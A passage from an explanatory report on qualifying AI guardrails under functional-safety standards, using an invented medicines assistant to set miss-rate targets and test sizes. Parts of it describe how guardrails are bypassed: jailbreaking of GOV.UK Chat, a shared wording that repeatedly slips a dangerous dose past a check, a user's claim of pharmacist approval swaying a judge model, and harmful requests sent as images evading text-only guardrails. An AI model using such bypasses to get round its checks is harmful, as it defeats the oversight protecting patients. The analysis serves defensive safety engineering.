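Hong and colleagues provide some evidence on how many rules would pass. They sorted 126 requirements for three agents, which handled customer service, a car's voice controls and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly all with only a simple check, such as comparing the customer's name with the name on the ticket. The researchers did the sorting themselves, and a language model had written the medical rules, so the share could differ for a real company's policy.

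The rules that code could not enforce were about tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and anything that took common sense. A company can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues give the example of an agent that may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code cannot determine whether a customer has asked, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The cruder rule would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

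For the medicines assistant, comparing a dose with the approved list is a precise enough task for code. But the assistant gives the dose in free text, so a phrase like "two tablets, then another if it still hurts" must first be converted into milligrams per day. If a language model does the conversion, the check is only as reliable as that model. The designers could instead make the assistant put the medicine, amount and frequency into separate fields, and use a template to generate the dose sentence from them. They would still need a less certain check for doses that appear elsewhere in the answer.

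### What the check has to see

A check can't apply even a precise rule if it lacks the necessary facts. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) examined this problem in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, using commands to industrial controllers, the computers that run machines. The same command from an operator, "set machine speed to 100 RPM", is acceptable if the light beam guarding the machine is clear but dangerous if somebody's arm is interrupting it.

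The researchers built 15 such pairs for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and in 12 pairs the states differed in a single value. Four openly available language models had to allow or deny each command. They were given first the command alone, then the command and the safety rules, and finally the command, the rules and the machine's state. The researchers ran each case five times and took the most frequent answer. A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer for both states.

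| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without the state were luck, because the model received identical text for both halves of the pair and its answers varied between runs. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, three of the models mostly reversed the answers they had previously got right, so they were responding to the values. Llama 3.1 8B still denied nearly everything.

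If the same command is safe in one case and dangerous in another, a check that sees only the command cannot distinguish them, however much the models improve. A consistent check gives the same answer both times and is wrong once. A check that answers at random does no better on average. If it allows the command with probability *q*, it is right in the safe case with probability *q* and in the dangerous case with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected number of correct answers is also one out of two.

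Ordinary accuracy scores did not show that neither model could tell safe cases from dangerous ones. Of the 50 test cases, 33 were dangerous. Mistral Small, given only the commands, denied all 50 and scored 66%, though this would have stopped the factory. Mistral 7B allowed all 50 and scored 34%.

Taukoor and colleagues also tested two ready-made text filters on single commands. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that were harmless under normal conditions, so its flags are little evidence that it took the machine's state into account.

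The test is small, and the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves. They ran nothing on a real machine and supplied complete and correct state values, so the scores in the last column may be too high for a factory with faulty sensors. The scores may also be too low for larger models. A simple program that applied the rules to the state got all 50 cases right, but the same rules had defined the right answers, so this shows only that the information was sufficient.

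A safe dose of medicine likewise depends on the patient. A gram of paracetamol is a normal dose for most adults but far too much for a toddler, so a check given only the text "take 1 g" cannot determine whether the dose is dangerous. The invented specification therefore gives the check access to the patient's age, weight and medical details. These values must be current, because a child's weight from two years ago could make the check approve the wrong dose. When a value is missing, the check should withhold the dose and refer the patient to the pharmacist.

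### Setting the target for the medicines assistant

All the figures for the medicines assistant are invented. It gives 1,000,000 answers a year, and one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, so the check faces 100 demands a year. The owner decides that at most one dangerous answer a year may reach a patient. With *h* = *d* × *p*, the target follows directly:

*p* ≤ 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01

The check may miss at most one demand in a hundred, a risk reduction factor of 100. This limit is a judgement about tolerable risk that the owner has to defend. Some patients would notice an absurd dose and ignore it, while others would follow it exactly.

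With 100 demands a year, the check is in what HSE calls high-demand mode. A factor of 100 leaves one dangerous answer a year, or about 0.0001 an hour, which is roughly eleven times the upper limit of SIL 1 in that mode, so it does not put the check at the better end of SIL 1. The comparison is loose, but the owner should not advertise the check as equivalent to SIL 1.

The target also depends on an estimate of the demand rate, which is hard to obtain for rare events. A pharmacist who reviewed 10,000 drafts would expect to find one dangerous dose but have about a 37% chance of finding none. If a new version of the model produced one dangerous draft in 2,000, the owner would need a factor of 500 to meet the same target.

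A check that withheld every answer would meet the target perfectly, so the specification also needs a limit on false alarms. If the check flags 1% of the 999,900 safe answers a year, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones. At three minutes each, the false alarms would take a pharmacist 500 hours a year, and a reviewer who finds that nearly every alarm is false may stop reading carefully. False alarms will outnumber true ones unless the check flags no more than about one safe answer in 10,000.

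The two limits conflict. In a classifier that scores each draft, a lower threshold catches more dangerous doses but also flags more safe ones. The owner should therefore set both limits before testing begins, so that the developers cannot choose a threshold that makes one of the results look good. The number of test cases needed to show a miss probability of 0.01 is a separate problem.

### Demands from people who try to get past the check

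The figure of 100 demands a year assumes that dangerous drafts come from the assistant's own mistakes. But users can look for weaknesses and return to any they find, whereas a petrol gauge does not stick more often because the switch above it is weak. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* (2024) attributes the chatbot's harmful outputs entirely to people who try to force them. That may be too strong, since models also make mistakes unprompted, but it means that the number of such demands depends on how many people try and how much they know.

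The developers of GOV.UK Chat kept part of their code secret because access to the prompts would give a malicious user a significant advantage, according to Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*. A target that relies on secret rules should list the secrecy among its conditions of use, because a leak could raise both the number of demands on the guardrail and the share it misses.

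A persistent user can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the attempts probably aren't independent, because a wording that works once will often work again. Suppose someone finds a wording that always gets a dangerous dose past the medicines check and posts it online, and 50 people each use it once. Adding these 50 misses to the one miss from the 100 accidental demands raises the overall miss probability to 51 out of 150, or 34%.

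Hong and colleagues point out that the same rule can serve safety or security, depending on whether the threat is an accident or an adversary. The owner of the medicines assistant would do better to write two targets. The 0.01 target can apply to accidental demands, whose rate can be estimated from ordinary use. For deliberate demands, the specification should state what the attacker knows about the check, how many attempts they get and what happens after repeated blocks. If the service suspended an account after five blocked drafts, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user with one account would have about a 5% chance of succeeding. A user with twenty accounts would again have a 63% chance.

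## What formal qualification requires and where guardrails fall short

The owner of the invented medicines assistant now has a specification for the check on its answers and a target of at most one miss in a hundred. Engineers have several accepted ways to show that a part meets such a target, some of which exist because designers often want to reuse a part that somebody else built for another purpose. Guardrail developers are usually in this position because many guardrails use a hosted language model, a general-purpose model that stays on its provider's servers and that customers use over the internet.

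### Three routes for software in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 gives designers three ways to justify using existing software in a safety function. All three also require a safety manual that describes the software precisely enough for someone else to assess a function that depends on it.

Compliant development means that the developers followed the standard from the start. They wrote down the safety requirements, traced each one through the design to the code and the tests, and chose their methods from tables that grade each method by SIL. For example, the tables recommend tests that run every program statement at SIL 1 and highly recommend them from SIL 2 upwards. This kind of evidence does not transfer well to learned models. A single question to a language model can run almost every line of the code that executes the model, so complete coverage reveals very little about what the model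 learned in training. The 2010 edition lists AI in one of these tables, as a method of correcting faults, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards.

A designer who claims that software is proven in use relies on its operating record instead. The software must have a narrow, well-specified function. The record must come from one specific configuration, under conditions that match or nearly match the new ones, and someone must have been recording the failures. *Pyro Electric Achieves IEC 61508 SIL Certification for RTD and Thermocouple Series* (Fisher, 2025), a notice from the certification company Risknowlogy, describes a typical case. The company certified an Indian manufacturer's temperature sensors on their performance in the field. Although the sensors are hardware, they show why this route suits simple parts, since a temperature sensor does much the same job at every plant.

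Annex D of part 7, which is guidance, gives the length of record needed. The software must have handled this many demands, or run for this many hours, without a single failure:

| SIL | Demands, low-demand mode (95% / 99% confidence) | Hours, high-demand or continuous mode (95% / 99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 / 460 | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 2 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 30 million / 46 million |
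| 3 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 300 million / 460 million |
| 4 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

The figures agree with simple arithmetic, since software that failed on one demand in a hundred would get through 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. They hold only if past demands resemble future ones, the runs are independent with respect to the cause of failure, and some mechanism would have detected any failure.

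The remaining route is the assessment of a development that did not comply. An assessor collects, after the fact, evidence that compliant developers would have produced along the way:

- precise requirements for the software in its new application;
- design documents detailed enough to compare with those requirements;
- records of tests and reviews covering all parts of the design and code;
- an analysis of every credible way in which the software could fail, with a measure against each;
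- evidence that functions nobody needs cannot interfere with the safety function;
- the exact configuration, including the environment in which the software runs.

This route suits a well-made general-purpose library. Assessors could review the code that runs a language model, but nobody can review the model's billions of learned parameters in the same way.

### Parts built for something else

The car, medical and nuclear industries each have their own procedures for parts that their makers did not develop for safety.

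ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D. Under part 8, a carmaker can qualify an existing software component by specifying what it must do, testing it against those requirements in normal and abnormal conditions, and listing its known errors. Part 8 also allows a proven-in-use argument, which relies on a part's service record, but a part for an ASIL D function needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. ISO/PAS 8926, published in 2024, covers existing software that does not fit the component procedure well, such as a large open-source operating system. Under this specification, the evidence a carmaker has to add depends on how complex the software is and how much is known about its origin.

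Makers of medical devices follow IEC 62304, which has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP) for software not developed for medical devices and older software without adequate development records. The manufacturer has to state what it needs from the SOUP item, identify the exact version and review the published list of faults for any that could create a hazard. A hosted model could probably get through this procedure more easily than any other, but acceptance as SOUP does not give the item a reliability figure. When manufacturers classify the risk of their software, they have to assume that it will fail, so the rest of the device has to provide the protection.

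American nuclear plants can use an ordinary commercial part in safety equipment after a process called commercial-grade dedication. The purchaser, or a company acting for it, identifies the part's critical characteristics, the ones it needs to perform its safety function. For a relay, these might include the voltage at which it closes and how fast it closes. The purchaser then verifies each characteristic by inspecting and testing the delivered part, surveying the supplier, watching the manufacture or examining the part's performance record. Tests on a delivered copy are rarely enough for software, so the purchaser normally has to look at how the supplier developed it.

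| Route | Main evidence | Help needed from the part's maker |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, compliant development | Records of a development that followed the standard | Full development records |
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Failure records for one configuration under matching conditions | Version control and failure reports |
| IEC 61508, assessment of a non-compliant development | Requirements, design, code, tests and failure analysis, collected afterwards | Access to the design and code |
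| ISO 26262-8, software component (cars) | Specification, tests against the requirements, known errors | Mainly the list of known errors |
| ISO 26262-8, proven in use (cars) | From 12 million hours without a relevant incident (ASIL A) to 1.2 billion (ASIL D) | Field data and control of changes |
| ISO/PAS 8926 (cars) | Evidence that grows with complexity and doubt about the origin | Varies with the software |
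| IEC 62304, SOUP (medical) | Stated requirements, exact version, review of published faults | Published fault lists |
| Commercial-grade dedication (US nuclear) | Verified critical characteristics | Access for a survey where tests are not enough |

### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

None of these routes was written for learned models. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The technical report gives an example scheme, not a set of requirements, for classifying uses of AI. An assessor assigns each use a technology class and a usage level.

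The class depends on what methods are available:

- In Class I, developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- In Class III, the standards are not enough and nobody has identified methods to make up the difference.

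Different elements of one system can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that execute a neural network can be in Class I while the trained network is in Class II or III. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer set by hand can be in Class I. A learned model can also be in Class I if engineers can extract what it learned, check it and apply it as ordinary engineering knowledge. For example, if a model trained on prescriptions had learned "flag more than 4 g of paracetamol a day", a pharmacist could confirm the rule and a programmer could code it.

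The usage level depends on the job the AI does. The examples in the last column are invented for the medicines assistant.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A language model that withholds dangerous drafts |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model that looks for signs of a fault in the check and alerts an engineer |
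| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the code of the dose check |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model that writes the code of an alarm, which a pharmacist then assesses |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The assistant itself, whose mistakes create the demands |
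| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model that summarises patients' feedback on a separate server |

The technical report combines the two in a matrix:

| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing risk reduction concepts can apply | Needs a set of requirements appropriate to the level | No suitable properties and methods known in 2024 |
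| D | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply |

Models at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, while those at level D may also continue learning in service.

A language model that withholds drafts is at level A1 and probably in Class III, so the matrix offers no way to qualify it. Moving it to level C, which includes AI that adds some risk reduction beyond what the safety argument needs, makes no difference because the Class III entry is the same there. This seems too strict for a judge model that the safety argument doesn't rely on, though even such a model could cause harm by withholding the instruction to call an ambulance. The owner would have to examine that possibility in any case.

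The classes are also partly circular. A technology belongs to Class II if somebody can find adequate extra methods for it, and finding them is most of the work of qualification. So an assessor can't simply place a small text classifier in Class II and conclude that it is fit for use. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) investigated the technical report and concluded, as their paper's title states, that there is *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

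### Three stages of realisation

For technology that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. In machine learning, the second stage includes training, and the third is the use of the trained model.

At each stage, the developers name the properties they want, break these down into topics, find detailed methods for each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. Suppose the medicines company trains its own classifier. It wants the data to cover all the patients it serves, and one topic is children with kidney disease. As a method, it could count the training examples for each medicine and age group, with a criterion of at least 200 in each. For training, it could want stable results, so it could repeat the training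 from several random starting points and limit how much the resulting models' outputs may differ. In use, it could want the classifier to detect drafts unlike anything in its training data, and require the software to withhold them.

The developers then combine the criteria in an overall acceptance argument, for example an assurance case, where they have to show that meeting the criteria satisfies a general test of acceptable risk, such as keeping the risk as low as reasonably practicable. This is the weakest step, because 200 examples per group do not imply any particular miss probability. Someone still has to argue that the methods meet the target of one miss in a hundred.

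A company that uses a hosted model can apply criteria only to the last stage, because the provider carried out the first two for its own purposes.

### The successor, and the specification for cars

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification with requirements, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. They first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they deleted that project and registered part 1 of a series. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. Part 3 has reached the furthest stage on record, a committee draft on which voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, experts from the AI committee and the functional safety committee are writing the series together.

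TS 22440 is still a committee draft and some way from publication, so a guardrail developer cannot yet obtain a certificate against it. The delay also affects IEC 61508, whose draft third edition relies on TS 22440 for Class II software.

Carmakers already have a document of this kind in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, December 2024), which concentrates on machine learning. It describes safety-related properties that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German certification company, explains that assessing the software alone is not enough for AI, because datasets, models, training processes and behaviour in operation can also affect safety. ISO 26262 does not fully cover these factors.

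ISO/PAS 8800 has limits that matter for guardrails. It does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail, and it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Work on metrics is also unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, lists two follow-up reports that began in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Still, engineers outside the car industry are borrowing the structure of ISO/PAS 8800. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026), a white paper from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, applies its lifecycle to detecting people near factory machines.

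### What certifiers have certified

Announcements of "certified AI" refer to different things. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, for the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned carmaker. The certificate covers the centre's management processes, so it is evidence that Dongfeng develops AI-based functions in an orderly way, but not that any particular function works. TÜV SÜD, another German certifier, has introduced a voluntary test mark for low-risk AI. Its first uses include software that reduces heat loss through automatic sliding doors, which is not a safety function.

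The clearest case of a certified AI-based safety function is NeuraSafe, a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta. It watches the area around a machine and, if it detects a person in a critical zone, can stop the machine, keep it from starting or sound an alarm. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the sensor had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind in the world to achieve this. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník describes this as a TÜV certification. According to the regional website Brno Region, the system includes a neural network that analyses the camera image.

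This certified product has a learned component somewhere in the chain, so it would be wrong to claim that no AI can get a SIL. The significance of the rating depends on how the assessors treated the neural network, which neither Invanta nor the trade weekly explains. A sensor that works in high-demand mode must have fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour to reach SIL 1. If people enter the zone ten times an hour, and every undetected entry counts as a dangerous failure, the sensor must miss fewer than one entry in a million. That may be possible because a camera takes many images of each person, but it would be a remarkable result for a neural network. If the limit covers only failures of the electronics, it is far easier to meet, and meeting it is little evidence that the network recognises a person crouching in a dark coat.

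The evidence probably did not come from a long service record. The trade weekly reported that Invanta had sold just over 70 units of its earlier, uncertified sensor since 2021. Seventy units running day and night would need almost five years to reach the three million failure-free hours in Annex D, and those hours would be for the earlier sensor, not the certified one.

The task also differs from that of a text guardrail. A person being inside the red zone is a physical fact that a tester can stage as often as necessary, in a fixed place with a fixed camera, whereas the input to a guardrail against harmful advice can be anything expressed in human language.

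### A guardrail on a hosted model, criterion by criterion

The routes differ in how strict they are, but six criteria appear in most of them. Suppose the owner of the medicines assistant builds the check as a written instruction to a hosted model. The model receives each draft with the patient's details and returns "allow" or "withhold".

#### Complete specification

The owner can meet this criterion for the check but not for the model. The approved dose list defines a demand, and the owner can fill in the other fields. But the model has many abilities that the check doesn't need, including following instructions in any text it reads. A patient's question that contains "my pharmacist has already approved this dose" might therefore influence the verdict. The owner's code can handle unwanted outputs by treating every reply other than "allow" as "withhold", but that doesn't stop the patient's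 wording from influencing which reply the model gives.

When a hazard has no reference such as a dose list, even the check's specification will be incomplete. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a vague specification is likely to undermine the definition of a tolerable level of safety. A provider could help by offering a model trained for one narrow task and stating which inputs it covers.

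#### Fixed version

Functional safety certificates apply to exact versions. The certificate for an ultrasonic sensor from Sonair (2026) names the hardware version, the software version and the edition of the safety manual. TÜV Italia requires the holder of a certificate for a protective sensor to report even small modifications. Under its TÜV SÜD certificate, a safety controller from Pilz complies only if it meets the specifications in the current revision of the test report.

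A hosted model partly meets this criterion. Customers can often request a dated version, which should fix the model's weights. But the provider may still change the serving software or the filters around the model, and it decides when to withdraw the version. To meet the criterion fully, the provider would have to give one version number to everything that affects the output, announce every change beforehand and keep old versions available for years. Alternatively, the owner could run an openly available model on its own servers and freeze the whole installation.

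#### Known failure modes

The owner can list how the check as a whole might fail. The call may time out, the reply may be malformed, the model may refuse to answer, or it may return the wrong verdict. Code can handle the first three by withholding the draft. The wrong verdict is the dangerous failure, and listing it helps little. A fault-list entry for an ordinary software library typically gives the affected versions, the trigger and a workaround. An entry such as "Sometimes misjudges doses for children" gives no trigger, so the owner can't avoid the fault or test whether a new version has removed it.

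Providers could publish the failures that they and their customers find, in enough detail for others to reproduce them, and tell customers about each new one. That would meet the SOUP requirement reasonably well, but it would not satisfy an assessor who needs a list of every credible failure mechanism, because nobody can yet derive one from a trained model.

#### Service history under the same conditions

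At 100 demands a year, the medicines check would take three years to handle the 300 demands that Annex D gives for SIL 1, even if the low-demand column applied to it. The model, the instruction and the range of patients would all have to stay the same for those three years. GOV.UK Chat's developers chose GPT-4o for the guardrail, but only fifteen months later the official record listed a different model. A service history collected with GPT-4o would provide little evidence about its replacement.

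The provider's total traffic does not solve this, because although a model may have answered billions of questions, other customers gave it different instructions and drafts. A vendor that sold one fixed guardrail, with the same instruction for every hospital, could combine the histories of all its customers if their patients were similar enough. Even a good record might not persuade an assessor, because TR 5469 describes extending the statistical assumptions behind proven-in-use software to AI as a "relatively novel approach".

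#### Recorded failures

A service history counts as evidence of reliability only if somebody would have noticed the misses. The check logs every draft it withholds, but a draft it wrongly allows looks the same in the log as a safe one. Suppose the check misses ten of its 300 demands, over three times the target, and each miss has a one-in-five chance of coming to light through a complaint. The probability that none comes to light is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

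The owner largely controls whether this criterion is met. Pharmacists can review a random sample of the allowed drafts, and the owner can give patients an easy way to report a wrong dose. The provider's part would be to collect such reports from all customers and pass them on, as manufacturers do with faults in industrial equipment.

#### Access to the development

The owner cannot meet this criterion without the provider. Compliant development, after-the-fact assessment and, in practice, commercial-grade dedication of software all depend on seeing how the part was built. Providers publish model descriptions and test results, but an assessor would also want to see the training data relevant to medicines, the record of changes and the tests that the model failed. A provider could show these to an independent assessor in confidence, but it has little reason to do so for a customer with a small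 contract.

Openly available models solve only part of the problem. The owner can inspect and freeze the learned numbers, but usually doesn't get the training data or development records, and an assessor can learn little from the numbers themselves.

### Should the standards adapt?

Engineers disagree about what to do with parts that fail these criteria for reasons that better paperwork cannot fix. Some want to change the standards. In a talk at a European Space Agency conference, *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) praised the car specification because it does not simply patch AI into a conventional approach. They consider most of its technical content useful in other sectors, including aerospace. Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology is more cautious. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence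 in Functional Safety* (2024), it argues that the methods used to build AI differ so much from those in conventional standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments, but that they should still justify the system against the existing requirements and principles.

The best argument for adapting is that conventional parts cannot handle some hazards. No list of banned words can reliably recognise a conversation drifting towards self-harm. Conventional protection can also fail because people work around it. Technický týdeník reports, in an article that largely follows Invanta's account, that technicians in many factories bypass the locks on safety fences, and that laser barriers stop production for a passing cart or a drop of water. An uncertified camera that workers leave switched on may therefore prevent more injuries than a certified fence with a bypassed lock.

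Others would keep learned components outside the safety function until somebody knows how to assess them. The IET itself recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe. The Fraunhofer IKS white paper is optimistic about detecting people with AI, yet it concludes that technical and legal obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Invanta's certificate, unless one treats SIL 1 as a modest exception. If adapting too early led to some certificates resting on weaker evidence, buyers could no longer rely on a SIL without knowing how the part works. On this view, the AI can do the difficult work while a simple conventional function limits what it can do.

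Which side is right depends a good deal on the hazard. Where plain code can check the medicines assistant's doses, there is no good reason to put a language model in the safety function. But plain code can't adequately detect talk of self-harm, so keeping learned components out would leave the company with human reviewers, a more restricted product or a guardrail that can't be credited with reducing risk. Adapted standards would be most useful in such cases, but TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 mainly organise the safety argument and don't provide a way to derive a miss probability from the training evidence.

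Kindermann heads functional safety at the German sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and follows the work on TS 22440. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), he writes that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He adds that he may some day have to defend not having used it, because it would have prevented an accident.

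He would ask about requirements management, configuration control and solid proof that the concept is valid even for functions below SIL 1, where the risk reduction factor is at most about ten and some engineers would regulate only lightly. His reason is that he has watched people put data into a system and cheer when it behaved well. The owner of the medicines assistant can manage the requirements today and control every part of the configuration except the hosted model, but the proof will have to come mostly from tests.

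## Testing how often the guardrail fails

The check on the medicines assistant must miss no more than one dangerous draft in a hundred. To find out whether it does, the owner can feed it dangerous drafts and count how many it lets through. The owner first has to decide how many drafts are enough.

### How many trials without a miss

Suppose the check misses each dangerous draft with probability *p*. It catches any one draft with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* drafts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A poor check could get through a short test by luck, so the owner chooses *n* large enough that a check with miss probability *p* would have at most a 5% chance of catching everything:

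(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The owner can claim with 95% confidence that the check's miss probability is at most *p* if it catches all *n* drafts, where *n* is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. The proven-in-use counts in IEC 61508 are based on the same arithmetic.

| Miss probability to show | Risk reduction factor | Trials without a miss | Time to collect them at 100 demands a year |
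|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 3.5 months |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 3 years |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 years |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 years |

A check that only just meets the target, with a true miss probability of 0.01, will nearly always fail this test, because it has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 drafts without a miss. With a true miss probability of 0.001, the chance is 74%. The owner can use a longer test that allows a miss or two, since one miss in 473 drafts or two in 628 also shows a miss probability of at most 0.01. But the owner has to choose the length beforehand, because someone who keeps adding drafts until the numbers look right will eventually pass a check that misses too often.

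The formula works for false alarms too. To show that the check flags at most one safe draft in 10,000, the owner needs to run it on about 30,000 safe drafts and get no flags. Safe drafts are easy to find because nearly all of the assistant's drafts are safe.

### What the trials have to be like

The formula holds only if the trials are real demands, independent, drawn from the conditions of use, correctly labelled and run on an unchanged version of the guardrail.

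If the owner runs 10,000 ordinary drafts past the check and nothing goes wrong, that counts as about one trial, because only about one of the drafts is a real demand. Each demand must also reach the check the way it would in service. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two text-only guardrails that blocked none of 100 harmful requests sent as images, because the images never reached them. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent the same way, but they did tell harmful requests from harmless ones when they received text.

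It is hard to make generated test cases independent. A language model could write 299 dangerous drafts in an afternoon, but many would be near copies. If they fell into 30 groups of about ten, and the check caught or missed each group as a whole, the test would contain only 30 independent trials. A perfect score would then show a miss probability of at most 0.095, which is a risk reduction factor of about 10.

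The mix of test cases has to match the mix in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while the opposite mix gives 86%. In Germany, where there are about three dogs to every four cats, the right figure is 90.7%. The medicines check may well be worse at children's doses than at adults'. In that case, the owner has to estimate what share of dangerous drafts concern children and weight the results accordingly.

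The tested version of a guardrail includes its instructions and threshold as well as its model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave Google's ShieldGemma-2B the same 1,445 prompts with seven different instruction templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An update to the protected model can also affect a guardrail that is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps a probe's threshold fixed while the model changes, and counts the probe as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles or at least halves. Fewer false alarms can mean that the probe now flags less of everything, including what it should catch.

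### Fifteen misses in 299 drafts

Suppose pharmacists write 299 dangerous drafts in proportions that match the assistant's use, and the check lets 15 of them through, an observed miss rate of 5%. The true rate could be higher, so the owner also needs an upper bound, which is the miss probability at which 15 or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time. That bound is 7.6%, so the test supports a risk reduction factor of about 13, not 100. With 100 demands a year, the owner should expect about five dangerous answers to reach patients and plan for nearly eight.

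The developers will want to correct the 15 mistakes. If they then rerun the same 299 drafts, a perfect score shows little more than that they corrected those 15, so the second test needs new drafts.

Trying many versions causes a similar problem, even if each version is tested on new drafts. A version with a true miss probability of 0.01 passes one test in twenty by luck. If the developers test twenty such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

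### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far failure-free testing can take an assessor. Suppose software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

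*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify no better than even odds of another thousand. A widely quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. An assessor would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of this kind had prompted the original paper.

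Finding and fixing faults during the test brings diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones seldom show up. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

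An assessor can also consider how the developers worked, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence adds little. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous projects, an assessor with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Combining this evidence with a long test raises the provable reliability only slightly.

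They suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody needs such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, under which assessors could never assume a miss probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. IEC 61508-7 also recognises that it is difficult to show very high reliability by statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

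A computer can generate 30,000 harmful requests overnight, so testing a guardrail doesn't involve the long wait that testing aircraft software does, but the other assumptions still have to hold. Suppose one real harmful request in 500 is of a kind that the generator never produces, and the guardrail misses all of that kind. The true miss probability is then at least 0.002, even if the guardrail catches all 30,000 generated requests. For most guardrails, showing a factor of 100 by testing is already ambitious, and showing a factor of 1,000 would take unusually good knowledge of what users send.

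### Public benchmarks

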